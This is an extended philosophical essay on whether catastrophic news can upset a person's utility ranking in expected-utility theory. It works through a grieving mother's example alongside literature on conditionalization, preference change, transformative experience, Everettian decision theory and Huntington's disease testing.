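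An argument for updating beliefs could support updating utilities equally well. Before the letter arrives, Mara's best plan for responding to C, by her present probabilities and utilities, is to take the act with the highest sum of probability times utility over the states in C. She will carry out this plan if she conditionalizes, or if she leaves her probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1 and stops caring what her acts would have led to under S. She could also do both, because setting the utilities under S to 0 makes no difference once S has a probability of 0.

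We also cannot tell from Mara's choices among acts how much of their value comes from probability and how much from utility. If we described her as 50% rather than 90% confident that the ship was safe, we could compensate by multiplying all her utilities under S by 1.8 and all those under C by 0.2. The schooling would then be worth 18 and 0 in the two states, the year off 7.2 and 0.6, and giving everything away −36 and −4. The three expected utilities would still be 9, 3.9 and −20. Savage's theorem identifies 0.9 as her probability only because it requires that utilities not vary with the state in this way.

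### Reasons for updating beliefs

Vassend's conclusion seems right about the ranking of acts. But probabilities have other uses. If Mara recorded the loss only in her utilities, she would know what to do with her savings. She would still put the chance that her daughter was alive at 90%, however, and we would normally say that she was wrong about the ship.

The forum post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives two practical reasons for keeping probability and utility apart. In its example, someone with an idea for a startup finds it more comfortable to believe in a 90% chance of making $1 billion than in a 10% chance of making $9 billion. The expected profit is the same, but changing that probability also changes the probabilities of other things. The second reason is that nobody knows a better way to find the right combination of probability and utility than to get each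 of them right individually. Mara would face the first problem immediately. If she kept her probability that the ship was safe at 90%, she would have to remember to set the utilities under S to 0 in every other decision that depended on the ship's safety, such as whether to rent out her daughter's room.

Philosophers have also tried to justify conditionalization by the value of having accurate beliefs. *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) discusses one such argument, which its author developed with Hannes Leitgeb and which uses the same sum over the states in E. The agent works out how accurate each candidate set of new probabilities would be in each state that her evidence leaves open. She weights each accuracy by her old probability for that state and picks the candidate with the highest total. If she uses a suitable measure of accuracy, this is always the candidate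 that conditionalization gives.

Mara's news that the ship did not dock on time shows how this works. Let x be her new probability that it is late, and measure inaccuracy by the squared distance from the truth: (1 − x)² if the ship is late and x² if it is not. If she counts only the two states that remain, she should minimise

0.3(1 − x)² + 0.1x²,

which gives x = 0.75, as conditionalization does. If she also counted the state in which the ship docked on time, she would minimise 0.3(1 − x)² + 0.7x². That gives x = 0.3, her old probability, so the news would have had no effect on her.

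Dmitri Gallow objected that the usual arguments for maximising expected utility do not support leaving states out of the sum, since the remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1. He also thought that a person who cared only about accuracy had no reason to ignore states just because they conflicted with her evidence. He proposed keeping all the states and changing the measure of accuracy after the evidence arrives, giving every candidate the same constant value wherever the evidence is false. This also gives Mara 0.75. But his argument for changing one's beliefs starts with a change in what one values, and that change is formally the same as setting utilities to 0 outside E.

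*Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* defends the truncated sum, to which its author returned after accepting Gallow's remedy for a time. The defence adapts results by Martin Peterson and Kenny Easwaran, and starts from conditions on how an agent should combine given probabilities and utilities into preferences. One condition is that she should prefer an act that is better in every state compatible with her evidence. Another is that she should be indifferent between two acts that differ in only two of those states, if the two states are equally probable and each act is better in one of them by the same amount. These and some more technical conditions imply that she should rank acts by the truncated sum. In reply to Gallow's second objection, the paper argues that people who value accuracy want their beliefs to be accurate in the actual world, and that evidence rules out some worlds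 as not actual.

This reply works for money as well as for accuracy. Mara wants her savings to do some good in the world she lives in, so it makes sense for her to ignore what the schooling would have achieved if the ship had been safe. Gallow responded that the reply also implies that if Mara had read of the loss but not yet revised her probabilities, she ought to take the year off, even though the schooling would still have the higher expected utility by those probabilities. The author accepts this.

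Both methods, however, leave the utilities under C unchanged and differ only in how they treat S, which the news has ruled out. If Mara comes to want above all to give everything away, neither method can describe the change, because that act still has a utility of −20 under C. Changing the probabilities of S and C would not help, since the act has the same utility in both. Whether we record news in the probabilities or in the utilities is therefore partly a convention, but it is a real question whether the news changes how much better some outcomes are than others in the states it leaves open.

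### Learning as added indifference

Coussement, de Cooman and De Vos (2025), in *Conditioning and AGM-like belief change in the Desirability-Indifference framework*, model learning directly as a change in preferences. They start with the uncertain rewards, or *options*, that an agent wants and those she is indifferent to. The "called-off" version of an option pays nothing unless a given event occurs. When the agent learns that the event has occurred, she becomes indifferent between any two options that have the same called-off version. She now wants any option whose called-off version she wanted before.

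We can write Mara's acts as pairs of payoffs under S and C: (10, 0) for the schooling, (4, 3) for the year off and (−20, −20) for giving everything away. If the acts are called off unless C is true, they become (0, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −20). After learning C, Mara is indifferent between the year off and an option (1,000, 3), which would have been far better if the ship had been safe. But she prefers the year off to the schooling. Exchanging the schooling for the year off changes her payoffs by (−6, 3), or by (0, 3) if the exchange is called off unless C is true. Before the letter came, she wanted the exchange on that condition because it could bring her a gain and never a loss, so now that she has learned C, she wants to make it.

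*Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-Like Belief Change* (2025) shows that, for an agent with precise probabilities, this rule is the same as Bayes' rule. Ordinary learning therefore always makes people indifferent to some things they used to care about, and nobody should worry about that. Mara has stopped preferring better outcomes to worse ones only in a state she knows is not actual.

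This differs greatly from *flattening*, in which the agent becomes indifferent between all her options. Learning C would make Mara indifferent between all her options if her present utilities under C were all equal, but they are not, and conditioning on C cannot make them equal. By Coussement and colleagues' definitions, only the impossible event would make every agent indifferent between all options, whatever she wanted before, because it calls off everything, and nobody can learn that it has happened.

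### Whether any choice could refute the defence

A defender of fixed utilities might reply that we have written down the wrong table. If Mara wants to give everything away after reading about the loss, giving everything away must have had a high utility under C all along. Replacing the −20 under C with 10 would give exactly the preferences she has after the letter.

We can test this by giving Mara a choice before the letter comes. Suppose she can leave her bank one of two sets of instructions. Under both, the bank pays the school if the ship is safe. If the ship is lost, the bank funds her year off under the first set and gives everything away under the second. The second set is better by the revised table (10 against 9.3) but worse by her original table (7.0 against 9.3). If she chooses the year off before the letter comes and giving everything away afterward, neither table fits both choices.

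The defender might then say that Mara's new preference is a response to information beyond C. Her feelings on reading the letter could be evidence about what is good for her, perhaps by showing that she would find money a burden. But an agent who conditionalizes cannot expect her evidence to raise the value of an act on average. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she will have these feelings if she reads of the loss, and that giving everything away would then be worth 10 to her. For it to be worth −20 given C, it must be worth −50 if she does not have the feelings, since the average of 10 and −50 is −20. So if she read the letter without having the feelings, she ought to become much more opposed to giving everything away than she is now.

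She ought also to be keener to read the letter. If the year off is worth 3 with or without the feelings, reading first is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3) = 9.65,

instead of 9.3. The Mara whose ranking simply reverses would rather not read it at all. And if she is certain that reading of the loss would give her these feelings, the explanation fails completely, because there is no other case to bring the average down to −20. An explanation by information therefore has consequences that we can check, as long as we hold on to what Mara prefers now.

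The defender can escape these tests by describing the outcomes in still more detail. Having the bank give Mara's savings away on earlier instructions differs slightly from Mara giving them away herself, in grief, after reading the letter. If these are different outcomes, the first can have a utility of −20 and the second a utility of 10, and Mara's choices before and after the letter no longer conflict. But the same move would reconcile any pair of choices. Schwarz discusses several philosophers who make this complaint. Lara Buchak argues that unconstrained redescription would make the expected-utility model trivial. Jean Baccelli and Philippe Mongin argue the same and reject every kind of redescription.

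Others have proposed limits. John Broome suggested that we should treat outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Johan Gustafsson similarly proposed treating them as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain. Both tests clearly allow us to distinguish paying for a living daughter's schooling from paying for a dead daughter's. They probably also allow us to distinguish giving money away oneself from having a bank do it, since some people reasonably care about that. But the tests only determine which distinctions we may draw. Mara would also have to care about this one, and we have assumed that she does not. Before the letter, she ranks giving everything away last, even supposing that she has read of the loss and gives the money away herself.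 We could make the table fit her later choice only by misreporting what she wants now.

Another way to hold utilities fixed is to give up conditionalization. Perhaps Mara comes to believe, without good evidence, that giving her money away will bring her peace. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* allows for something like this in its middle model, which lets both an agent's information and her prior beliefs change while her fundamental desires stay fixed. This explanation will sometimes be right, and we might find out by asking Mara what she expects to happen. But if she expects neither peace nor any other benefit and still wants to be rid of the money, this explanation has no more support than the others.

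In such a case, it is more natural to say that the letter caused her new preference without giving her a reason for it. Her change from the schooling to the year off is different, because her daughter's death is a reason not to pay for the schooling. *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011) allows for preference changes that do not come from learning facts. It accepts that explaining every change by information is elegant and parsimonious, but argues that this leaves out the effects of experience and psychological change. It instead describes each option by many features, only some of which motivate the agent at a given time. The agent's preferences can change when different features begin to motivate her. Mara might, for example, stop caring how comfortable her life is, although she knows as well as before which options would make it comfortable.

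Explaining every change of preference by new information also requires us to attribute more and more attitudes to the agent. To treat Mara's reversal as a response to evidence, we had to give her a probability of having certain feelings, and utilities for each act with and without them. A different reversal would need different additions. At some point, it is simpler to suppose that her utilities changed than that she had all these attitudes before the letter came.

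### News without a column in the table

All these explanations also require Mara to have considered the news in advance. She could switch to the year off with her utilities unchanged because her table already had a column for the loss of the ship. If she had been certain that the ship was safe, C would have had a probability of 0, and conditionalizing on it would have meant dividing by 0. If she instead kept her old probabilities and set the utilities under S to 0, every act would score 0, and she would seem indifferent between all her options, although her preferences given C were as definite as ever.

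In *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, Siniscalchi (2026) considers the related problem of "implausible" events, which have a prior probability of zero but which the agent still regards as possible, and which can sometimes influence her choices beforehand. He shows that inferring from an agent's choices what she would believe after such an event requires some departure from expected-utility maximisation, and that his own theory, structural rationality, is the smallest departure that suffices. So when news had a prior probability of zero, expected-utility theory needs changing even to account for beliefs, before any question about utilities arises.

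Siniscalchi's agents have at least thought of the event. If it had never occurred to Mara that the ship might sink, C would not be among her states, and she would have no utilities of 0, 3 or −20 to keep. She would have to decide for the first time what she wanted in that situation. We could say she had those utilities without knowing it, but none of her choices before the letter would be evidence for that.

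She might also foresee the loss but misjudge what it would be like. Suppose her utility of 3 for the year off was an average, because she thought a year alone after her daughter's death was equally likely to be a comfort worth 8 or a misery worth −2. If she then finds it a misery, she has learned which it is, and her utilities have not changed. But if she had been sure it would be worth 3, conditionalization could not take her from 3 to −2, because she had given zero probability to any state in which it was worth so little.

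## How news can destroy a utility ranking

Ramsey remarked that learning q may upset a man's other beliefs, and we can put this in terms of bets. A bet on p that counts only if q is true shows how strongly he believes p given q, but it cannot show how strongly he will believe p once he has learned q, because he makes the bet before learning q.

The instructions Mara leaves with her bank have the same limitation. They show her conditional preference given C, but to find her post-news preference we have to ask her again after she has read the letter.

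In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey holds that conditioning is the right way to update beliefs if and only if the person fully believes what she has learned and her probabilities conditional on it have not changed (Rigidity). He takes the old and new probabilities as given and asks whether conditioning leads from one to the other. We can ask the same question about Mara's rankings before and after the letter.

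A mismatch does not by itself show that the news was catastrophic. Mara may have failed to conditionalize, or the letter may have told her more than that the ship is lost. But suppose it tells her only that, and she believes it completely. Her ranking could still break down in at least four ways:

| Mara's utilities if the ship is lost | Schooling | Year off | Give everything away |
|---|---|---|---|
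| Before the letter | 0 | 3 | −20 |
| After flattening | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After a reversal | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| After a gap opens | 0 | 3 | unsettled between −20 and 10 |
| After a loss of outcomes | none | none | none |

### Indifference between everything

One of Savage's axioms requires the agent to prefer at least one outcome to another. Siniscalchi lists a version of it, Non-Degeneracy, among the conditions from which Peter Fishburn derived a utility function and a unique probability function. It looks like a formality, but without it we cannot infer anybody's probabilities from her choices. To find out whether Mara thinks rain or snow more likely tomorrow, we can offer her a prize if it rains or the same prize if it snows, and see which she takes. This works only if she would rather have the prize than not. If every outcome has the same utility c, then for every act f

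EU(f) = Σ p(s) · c = c,

whatever the probabilities are. Every probability function then fits her choices equally well. She may have perfectly definite beliefs and be able to tell us what they are, but we could not check from her choices whether she had conditionalized on the letter.

Complete flattening is therefore a demanding condition. If Mara no longer cares what happens to her savings but still prefers tea to coffee, we can recover her probabilities by offering her bets with tea as the prize.

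Her preferences also don't weaken gradually until they flatten. Suppose the letter multiplies all her utilities under C by some number a. If a is positive, her preferences stay exactly the same. With a = 0.001, the year off is worth 0.003 instead of 3 and giving everything away is worth −0.02 instead of −20, but she still makes all the same choices. She becomes indifferent only at a = 0. Expected-utility theory therefore cannot describe someone who cares half as much about everything as she used to.

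Halving the scale factor a can describe someone who cares half as much about everything except effort. Suppose Mara prefers a year off to school by 3 units when a is 1. The bank will pay the school unless she goes to the bank to stop it, and the effort of the trip lowers her utility by 1, so she goes. If a falls below one third and the effort of the trip still counts for 1, she stays at home. To an observer, this would look like indifference, but she would still choose the year off if someone from the bank came to her door and she didn't have to make the trip.

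Indifference between acts can also come from a belief. Finkelstein (2009), in *Has the Born rule been proven?*, describes a Stoic who does not care which game of chance he plays, because he expects to win the largest possible prize in all of them. He would still rather receive $1 than nothing, so a constant utility function misdescribes what he wants even though it fits his choices perfectly. Finkelstein compares him to someone choosing between a game that pays $1 and one that pays $0 without knowing which is which. Mara would be in much the same position if she came to believe that anything she tried would turn out equally badly. She would have no preference among her three acts, but she would still rather have a peaceful year than a wretched one. This change in her beliefs would not affect her utility ranking.

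Whether a preference survives catastrophic news also depends on what we take a preference to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that to prefer A to B is, roughly, to take A to be more desirable or choice-worthy, but adds that what this means is open to argument. Mara might lie in bed for a month, tell anyone who asks that a year off would be the best use of the money, and feel no inclination to arrange it. She would then have kept her preferences if they are judgements, but lost most of them if they are dispositions to choose.

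### Reversal

Mara's ranking reverses if she ranks two outcomes one way now, on the supposition of C, and the other way once she has learned C. She can still satisfy all of Savage's axioms both before and after the letter, so an economist who met her only before it, or only after it, would find nothing unusual. Axioms about her preferences at a single time therefore cannot rule out a reversal.

The table shows only a partial reversal. Giving everything away has moved from last place to first, but Mara still prefers the year off to the schooling. In a complete reversal, a would be negative. With a = −1, for example, giving everything away would be worth 20, the schooling 0 and the year off −3.

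Many apparent preference reversals are only changes of belief. For example, Stigler and Becker explained changes in fashion by a constant taste for distinction. It would be more like a real reversal if Mara felt so guilty about letting her daughter sail that she decided she must have nothing, even though she expected no benefit from it.

### Gaps

Expected-utility theory assumes that preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. After the letter, Mara might be unable to compare the year off with giving everything away, which is different from being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding a small gift to one option should make her prefer it. If she still cannot choose after the addition, her ranking is incomplete.

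We can represent her incomplete preferences with two utility functions, where she prefers one act to another if and only if both functions assign the first a higher utility. Suppose both assign 0 to the schooling and 3 to the year off, while one assigns −20 to giving everything away and the other assigns it 10. She then prefers the year off to the schooling, but cannot rank giving everything away against either. Adding something worth 1 to giving everything away changes its utilities to −19 and 11, so she still cannot rank it against the other two.

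Beliefs can also cause gaps in a ranking. In Siniscalchi's example, a car manufacturer, perhaps in the early 2000s, is virtually certain that neither battery-powered nor fuel-cell cars will prove viable, and it may have no idea which is less unlikely. It then cannot rank a bet that pays 1 if fuel cells work against a bet that pays 2 if batteries work, and raising the battery payment would not help. The manufacturer knows what it wants, since it prefers 2 to 1 if batteries work, but it cannot compare the likelihoods of two remote possibilities. Mara's gap comes from her preferences over outcomes, because she is certain that the ship is lost and still cannot compare them.

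Learning normally fills gaps in incomplete preferences, whereas Mara's letter would open one by removing a comparison she had already made. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) models an agent who starts with incomplete preferences and adds comparisons as she learns. In that model, if a single utility function represents her preferences before she learns something, the same function represents them afterwards, with updated probabilities.

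### When the outcomes disappear

Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) is about the Crow, a people of the North American plains who moved onto a reservation in the 1880s. Before that, they lived by hunting buffalo and fighting their neighbours, especially the Sioux. A Crow warrior gained honour by "counting coup", for example by striking an armed enemy with a stick before harming him. He might also plant a coup-stick in the ground during a battle and refuse to retreat beyond it. Late in life, their chief Plenty Coups told his story to a white friend, but said little about the years after the buffalo were gone except that "after this nothing happened".

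Lear considers whether Plenty Coups was simply depressed, but proposes another reading, in which planting a coup-stick makes sense only where tribes fight each other. After the United States government ended those battles, a man could still push a stick into the ground, but this could no longer count as planting a coup-stick or as failing to plant one. Much of Crow life, even preparing meals, had been preparation for hunting or war, so people could keep doing many of the same things without their counting as the same acts.

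Suppose a young warrior's utility function covered outcomes such as dying bravely, counting coup and running away. On the reservation, he might still have ranked counting coup above running away, but none of his remaining options led to any of these outcomes. If the government offered him a plough or a place at a boarding school, his old function was not defined for either. Formally, the breakdown occurs when the outcomes an agent can still bring about lie outside the set on which the agent's utility function was defined.

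This differs from flattening, in which every outcome has a utility and all the utilities are equal. It also differs from the ordinary effect of bad news. The loss of the ship makes it impossible for Mara to pay for a living daughter's education, but she had already ranked the remaining outcomes, with utilities of 0, 3 and −20. Savage's theory does not capture this difference very well. It requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, so the warrior would have had to rank an act that resulted in his counting coup in a world without enemies. He could perhaps have produced such a ranking, but it would not have helped him decide about the plough.

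The Crow still made choices after the buffalo had gone. Plenty Coups took up farming and went to Washington to defend his people's land. So an agent can still have preferences after losing outcomes, but he cannot get the new preferences from his old utilities by conditionalization.

### Being told and undergoing

The philosopher L. A. Paul made a related problem famous in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is *epistemically* transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned without having it, such as what it is like to taste a durian. It is *personally* transformative if it changes your deepest preferences. Paul argues that having a child is often both. Before you have one, you do not know what it will be like for you, so you cannot base a utility on that, and afterwards you may care about different things.

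Catastrophic news also changes what people want, but the cause is different. You have to have a child to learn what it is like, and hearing that you are going to have one is not enough. Mara's ranking, however, can change just because somebody tells her something. It would reverse even if the ship were safe and the letter she trusts completely were mistaken, and it would stay the same if the ship sank but the letter never arrived.

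Paul's problem also arises earlier, because the agent cannot assign one of the utilities before she chooses. Mara had a definite utility for each act if the ship was lost, and these utilities might have been quite reasonable, but she will not choose by them afterwards. Someone who had already lost a child, and so knew what such grief was like, would avoid much of Paul's problem but could still have Mara's.

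The line between news and experience is not always sharp, because grief is an experience, and Mara's begins when she reads the letter. If she wants to give everything away as soon as she puts the letter down, the news changed her, but if she comes to want this only after a year of living alone, it is better to say that the year did. Many real cases probably involve both.

### News that had probability zero

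Comparing preferences before and after the news is harder if the agent had ruled the news out. This can happen to someone who has only conditionalized. Suppose Mara's letter says that the ship is safe. She becomes certain of S, and her probability for C drops to zero. The next day, a second letter says that there was a mistake and the ship is lost.

The usual formula for conditionalization would now require Mara to divide by zero. In *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, Rescorla uses the term "null updating" for learning something that had probability zero. Some philosophers try to avoid it by requiring a rational agent to give every possibility a positive probability. Rescorla objects that conditionalization itself breaks this rule, since it gives probability zero to whatever conflicts with the evidence, as it did to C when Mara read the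 first letter.

Null updating is also routine in science, where measured quantities vary continuously. Suppose Mara knows that the ship sank during a ten-hour night, with all moments equally likely, and that the chance that another ship saw it was 0.4 in the first five hours and 0.1 in the last five. Each exact moment has probability zero. Yet if she learns that the ship sank at exactly 11.17, in the first half of the night, she should obviously be 40% confident that somebody saw it. Kolmogorov's theory of conditional probability gives this result by requiring that her conditional probabilities, averaged over any stretch of the night, agree with her ordinary ones. Over the whole night, the average is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, which was her probability before she knew the time. Rescorla proves that, in learning situations of this kind, updating by Kolmogorov's conditional probabilities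 is the only rule that avoids a sure loss.

This does not help with the second letter. If C as a whole has probability zero, the average over C is zero whatever conditional probabilities Mara adopts, so Kolmogorov's formula reduces to 0 = 0. She needs conditional probabilities that do not come from her unconditional ones. A *conditional probability system* can supply them. It lists her probabilities given each thing she might learn, including things to which she gives probability zero. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which is about agents who revise their causal models, uses such a system so that an agent can still condition on a probability-zero event.

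Conditional preference has the same problem. Savage defined it by comparing acts that differ only if C is true. To find out what Mara prefers given C, we ask whether she would rather have (10, 3) or (10, 0), where the first number is the payoff under S and the second is the payoff under C. If C has probability zero, an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between any two acts that differ only under C, including these. By Savage's definition, then, she is indifferent between all options given that the ship is lost. Her preferences after reading the second letter would match these conditional preferences if she lost all interest in life, but not if she sensibly chose the year off, even though nothing would have gone wrong in that case.

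Siniscalchi's theory avoids this result. It represents Mara's certainty of S by a sequence of probabilities for C that shrink towards zero, such as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, .... She prefers one act to another if it is eventually better along every such sequence that fits her conditional beliefs. When C has probability 1/k, (10, 3) is better than (10, 0) by 3/k, which is always positive. She therefore prefers (10, 3), which shows that she prefers the year off given C. But she prefers paying for the schooling (10, 0) to taking the year off (4, 3), because the advantage of the schooling approaches 6 as the probability of C shrinks. Possibilities that she is virtually certain won't happen can break ties, but they cannot outweigh a definite loss.

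We can therefore say what a breakdown is even for news that had probability zero. However, one of the theory's assumptions bears on flattening. Siniscalchi strengthens Non-Degeneracy to require that, for every event the agent might observe, she prefers some outcome to another on the supposition of that event. He calls this requirement substantive because it means that all these events matter to her preferences. The theory excludes an agent who is indifferent to everything on the supposition of C. An agent who has preferences given C now, but would lose them on hearing the news, need not violate the requirement, since the axioms govern the preferences she has beforehand. The theory uses the same utility function for every event, so it allows for surprising news but still describes the agent's view of it by a single ranking.

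### The argument that utilities cannot be constant

Catastrophic news gives rise to a short argument against the fixed-utility assumption:

1. If an agent's utilities are constant and she conditionalizes, then after learning E she must prefer what she earlier preferred on the supposition of E.
2. For some possible news, her preferences would not match in this way, even if she conditionalized.
3. She can foresee this.
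4. So she cannot treat her utilities as constant.

Premise 1 follows from arithmetic, at least when E had a positive probability. People use expected-utility theory to plan, and planning needs a connection between preferences at different times, even if the theory itself only describes preferences at one time and makes no demand on how they develop. In *Unintended Consequences*, for example, an agent values an action by its immediate payoff plus a discounted value for what she will be able to do afterwards. The discounted part is a maximum over her later actions, as in step 3 of Good's proof, so the formula misvalues what she does today if she wants something else tomorrow.

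Premise 2 is more open to dispute, because Mara might have been able to work out the change in advance if she had thought harder. *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (2020) distinguishes two ways a change of preference can count as updating. The agent may learn that some event has occurred, or she may realise that one contingency implies another. Mara might have known that the sailors' families lived on their wages without connecting this with the loss of the ship. When she reads the letter, she sees that the families will go hungry, and she wants to give them everything she has. She has only realised what C implies, although her preferences appear to have reversed.

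That explanation has limits. In the same model, an agent can come to accept new implications but cannot forget those she already accepted. If Mara always understood that giving everything away would leave her without food in winter, she must still understand it. And if she only wants to be rid of the money and does not care who gets it, there seems to be no new implication for her to realise.

A more common reply is that such a change would be irrational, and that expected-utility theory is about rational agents. This doesn't refute premise 2, which is about what would happen, not what ought to happen. Neth's agent who might have a stroke can be rational today and still expect to reason badly tomorrow. If Mara expects to respond irrationally, she has even more reason to plan for it now.

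It is also hard to say which rule of rationality she would break. A reversal violates no axiom about preferences at a single time. Flattening violates Savage's requirement that she prefer something to something else, but that axiom seems to be there to make his theorem work, and a person who wants nothing has not obviously made a mistake. Gaps violate completeness, but many philosophers doubt that rationality requires it, and Siniscalchi gives it up even for agents who are sensible about unlikely events. A Crow warrior on the reservation made no error. The critic needs a further principle that a person's later preferences ought to agree with her earlier ones, which the diachronic Dutch book did not provide.

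The critic could reply that an ideally rational agent would not break down. But then rationality would require a person to withstand the death of their child emotionally. Mara's inability to keep wanting what she wanted before may be a misfortune rather than a defect in her reasoning. And if she does break down, a theory of an ideal agent who does not is a bad guide to whether she should open the letter.

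Premise 3 is true in some cases and false in others. Mara may remember that after an earlier bereavement she gave away things she later needed, and so be able to estimate the chance of a reversal. She cannot do that for news she has never thought of. A person may also foresee that her ranking will break down without foreseeing what will replace it. According to Lear, Plenty Coups had a dream as a boy that the elders of his tribe took to mean that the buffalo would disappear and that the Crow must learn from others to survive. The Crow could expect their way of life to end and hope that something good would follow, but they had no idea what that would be.

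This difference affects what Mara can calculate. If she is sure that her ranking would reverse, reading the letter before she chooses is worth 7.0 by her present utilities. If she expects flattening instead, the answer depends on what an indifferent person does with her savings. If she would pick one of the three acts at random, reading first is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (0 + 3 − 20)/3 ≈ 8.4,

which is still less than the 9.0 she gets by paying the school at once. If she would do nothing and let the bank pay the school, it is worth exactly 9.0. When she foresees a gap, she knows only that she will take the year off or give everything away, so the value lies somewhere between 7.0 and 9.3. When she foresees a loss of outcomes, she may not be able to list her later options, and there is nothing to calculate.

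The strength of the conclusion depends on what "treat her utilities as constant" means. If the premises are true of Mara, she cannot rely on her present utilities to predict what she will choose after the letter. It does not follow that she should stop using them to decide what to do today. The 7.0 and the 8.4 are expected utilities by her present ranking, and comparing them gives her the reason to leave the letter unopened. The argument therefore threatens expected-utility theory as an account of how choices fit together over time, but not as an account of a single choice.

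### Diachronic consistency and its exceptions

An axiom of rationality used in the philosophy of quantum mechanics closely resembles Premise 1. According to the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible result of a quantum measurement occurs, each on its own branch of the world. Each branch contains a successor of the person who made the measurement. Quantum theory gives each branch a weight, which ordinary quantum mechanics treats as the probability of the result (the *Born rule*). But if every result occurs, it is unclear what these weights could be probabilities of. David Deutsch suggested that decision theory could answer this, by showing that a rational person who believed in many worlds would make choices as if the weights were probabilities. Wallace (2009) gave a rigorous proof of this in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic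 assumptions*.

One of his axioms is *diachronic consistency*, which Finkelstein paraphrases as follows. Suppose an agent plays a game, and his successor on each branch then chooses between two further games, an original and an alternative. If no successor prefers the alternative and at least one prefers the original, the agent must also prefer the plan that contains the original.

Mara's reversal violates this axiom. The letter can be treated as the game, with one successor who reads that the ship is safe and another who reads that it is lost. Consider two plans that both pay the school if the ship is safe. If it is lost, Mara gives everything away under the first plan and takes the year off under the second. The successor who reads of the loss prefers the first plan, and the other has no preference because the plans are the same for her. By the axiom, Mara should therefore prefer the first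 plan, but by her present utilities it is worth 7.0 and the second 9.3. The combination of her earlier and later preferences is inconsistent with the axiom, but the axiom does not determine which of them she should give up.

Finkelstein thinks a rational agent can violate the axiom. He describes an Egalitarian who wants his successors to fare as equally as possible. The Egalitarian prefers an equal chance of $2 or $3 to an equal chance of $1 or $4, although both average $2.50. His successors will not share his concern for equality across branches, because each has descendants only on his own branch. Finkelstein compares the Egalitarian to a grandfather who wants all his grandchildren to do equally well, while each of his children cares only about their own. The agent's concern made sense only while several futures were open to him, so its lapse when he found himself in one of them is not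 a breakdown.

According to Finkelstein, Wallace gives an example of someone who knows that his future self will not share his concerns, and concedes that an "isolated occurrence" of inconsistency might not be irrational. Wallace defends the axiom by arguing that if such violations were widespread, "agency in the Everett universe is not possible at all". People would branch trillions of times a second, and they could not carry out any plan if their preferences kept diverging. Finkelstein replies that nobody has to make decisions trillions of times a second, and that the danger of widespread violations is no reason to forbid every one.

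Finkelstein's reply seems right for catastrophic news, which is rare. Most of what people learn doesn't change what they want. For example, Greaves and Myrvold (2008), in *Everett and evidence*, defend an account of how the statistics of repeated experiments can confirm a many-worlds theory, and a physicist who reads such statistics will seldom want different things afterwards. A person can plan as if her preferences will be consistent over time and still allow that a few pieces of news would change them. But Wallace's proof uses the axiom without exceptions, so allowing a few is a bigger problem for him than for Mara. Mandolesi (2018), in *Analysis of Wallace’s Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, reports that the proof is mostly correct as mathematics but that its axioms are not reasonable enough to be "mandates of rationality". His reasons concern physics and ambiguities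 in Wallace's concepts more than grief.

The problem of catastrophic news is hard to credit to any one author. Ramsey stated it for beliefs, and the exception that Finkelstein attributes to Wallace extends it to preferences. Re-calibration and the shutdown model have no clear originator either, though two of Finkelstein's agents resemble them. The Stoic's choices fit a constant utility function, which re-calibration would have to produce for someone who had become indifferent among all outcomes. The Optimist, in one version, is so frail that he dies at once if he fails to win the largest prize, so he ignores every branch on which he would be disappointed. Finkelstein offers both as counterexamples to Wallace, not as models of someone waiting for a letter like Mara's.

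## What happens to people's preferences after disasters and devastating diagnoses

Apart from the Crow, the people described so far whose rankings broke down are fictional. Researchers have also studied how real people respond to terrible events, though mostly to answer other questions. Some of these people had only received bad news, while others had lived through an earthquake, a flood or a war.

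### The test for Huntington's disease

The closest real parallel to Mara's letter is the result of a blood test for Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder of the nervous system that usually appears between the ages of 30 and 50. It causes involuntary movements, impaired thinking and psychiatric problems. There is no cure, and people die about 20 years after it begins. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of having inherited the gene responsible, and since 1993 a test has shown for certain who has it. Someone who feels well can therefore learn that she will develop the disease, although her health and finances don't change on the day she gets the result.

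Most people at risk of Huntington's disease choose not to find out whether they will develop it. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey studied 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who had a close relative with the disease and had not been tested when they joined. Over about ten years, fewer than 10% took the test to learn their status. More people say they would take a genetic test than actually take one.

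The low uptake is puzzling because the test costs little and could improve decisions about children, education and retirement. Mara had a reason not to open her letter, since by her present utilities she would choose badly after reading it. Oster and colleagues propose a different reason, which doesn't require anyone's utilities to change. In their model, people enjoy looking forward to a good future. An untested person can choose to believe she is healthy, but she then has to act on that belief and will plan badly if she is wrong. After the test, she can no longer choose what to believe.

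In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose a woman at risk gains 8 units of utility from believing she is healthy, loses 10 if she carries the gene but lives as if she were healthy, and loses 1.2 from the time and trouble of taking the test.

| Chance that she carries the gene | Value of not taking the test | Value of taking it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 − 0.5 × 10 = 3 | 0.5 × 8 − 1.2 = 2.8 |
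| 90% | 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1 | 0.1 × 8 − 1.2 = −0.4 |

She refuses the test when her risk is 50% and takes it when her risk is 90%. Similarly, the participants were more likely to get tested if they had emerging symptoms.

Their beliefs also fit the model. Investigators examined the participants for signs of the disease but did not tell them the findings. Those with unmistakable signs put their chance of carrying the gene at 52% on average, and 11% of them said they had no chance. Someone who refused the test only because she feared she would stop caring about her life would have no reason to be so optimistic.

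The disease might also explain some of this optimism, because it affects thinking and may keep people from noticing their own symptoms. A reply to Oster and colleagues is titled *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*. A person who noticed no symptoms might still put her risk near 50%, and the average of 52% is close to that. But failing to notice symptoms would not give her a reason to put her risk at zero.

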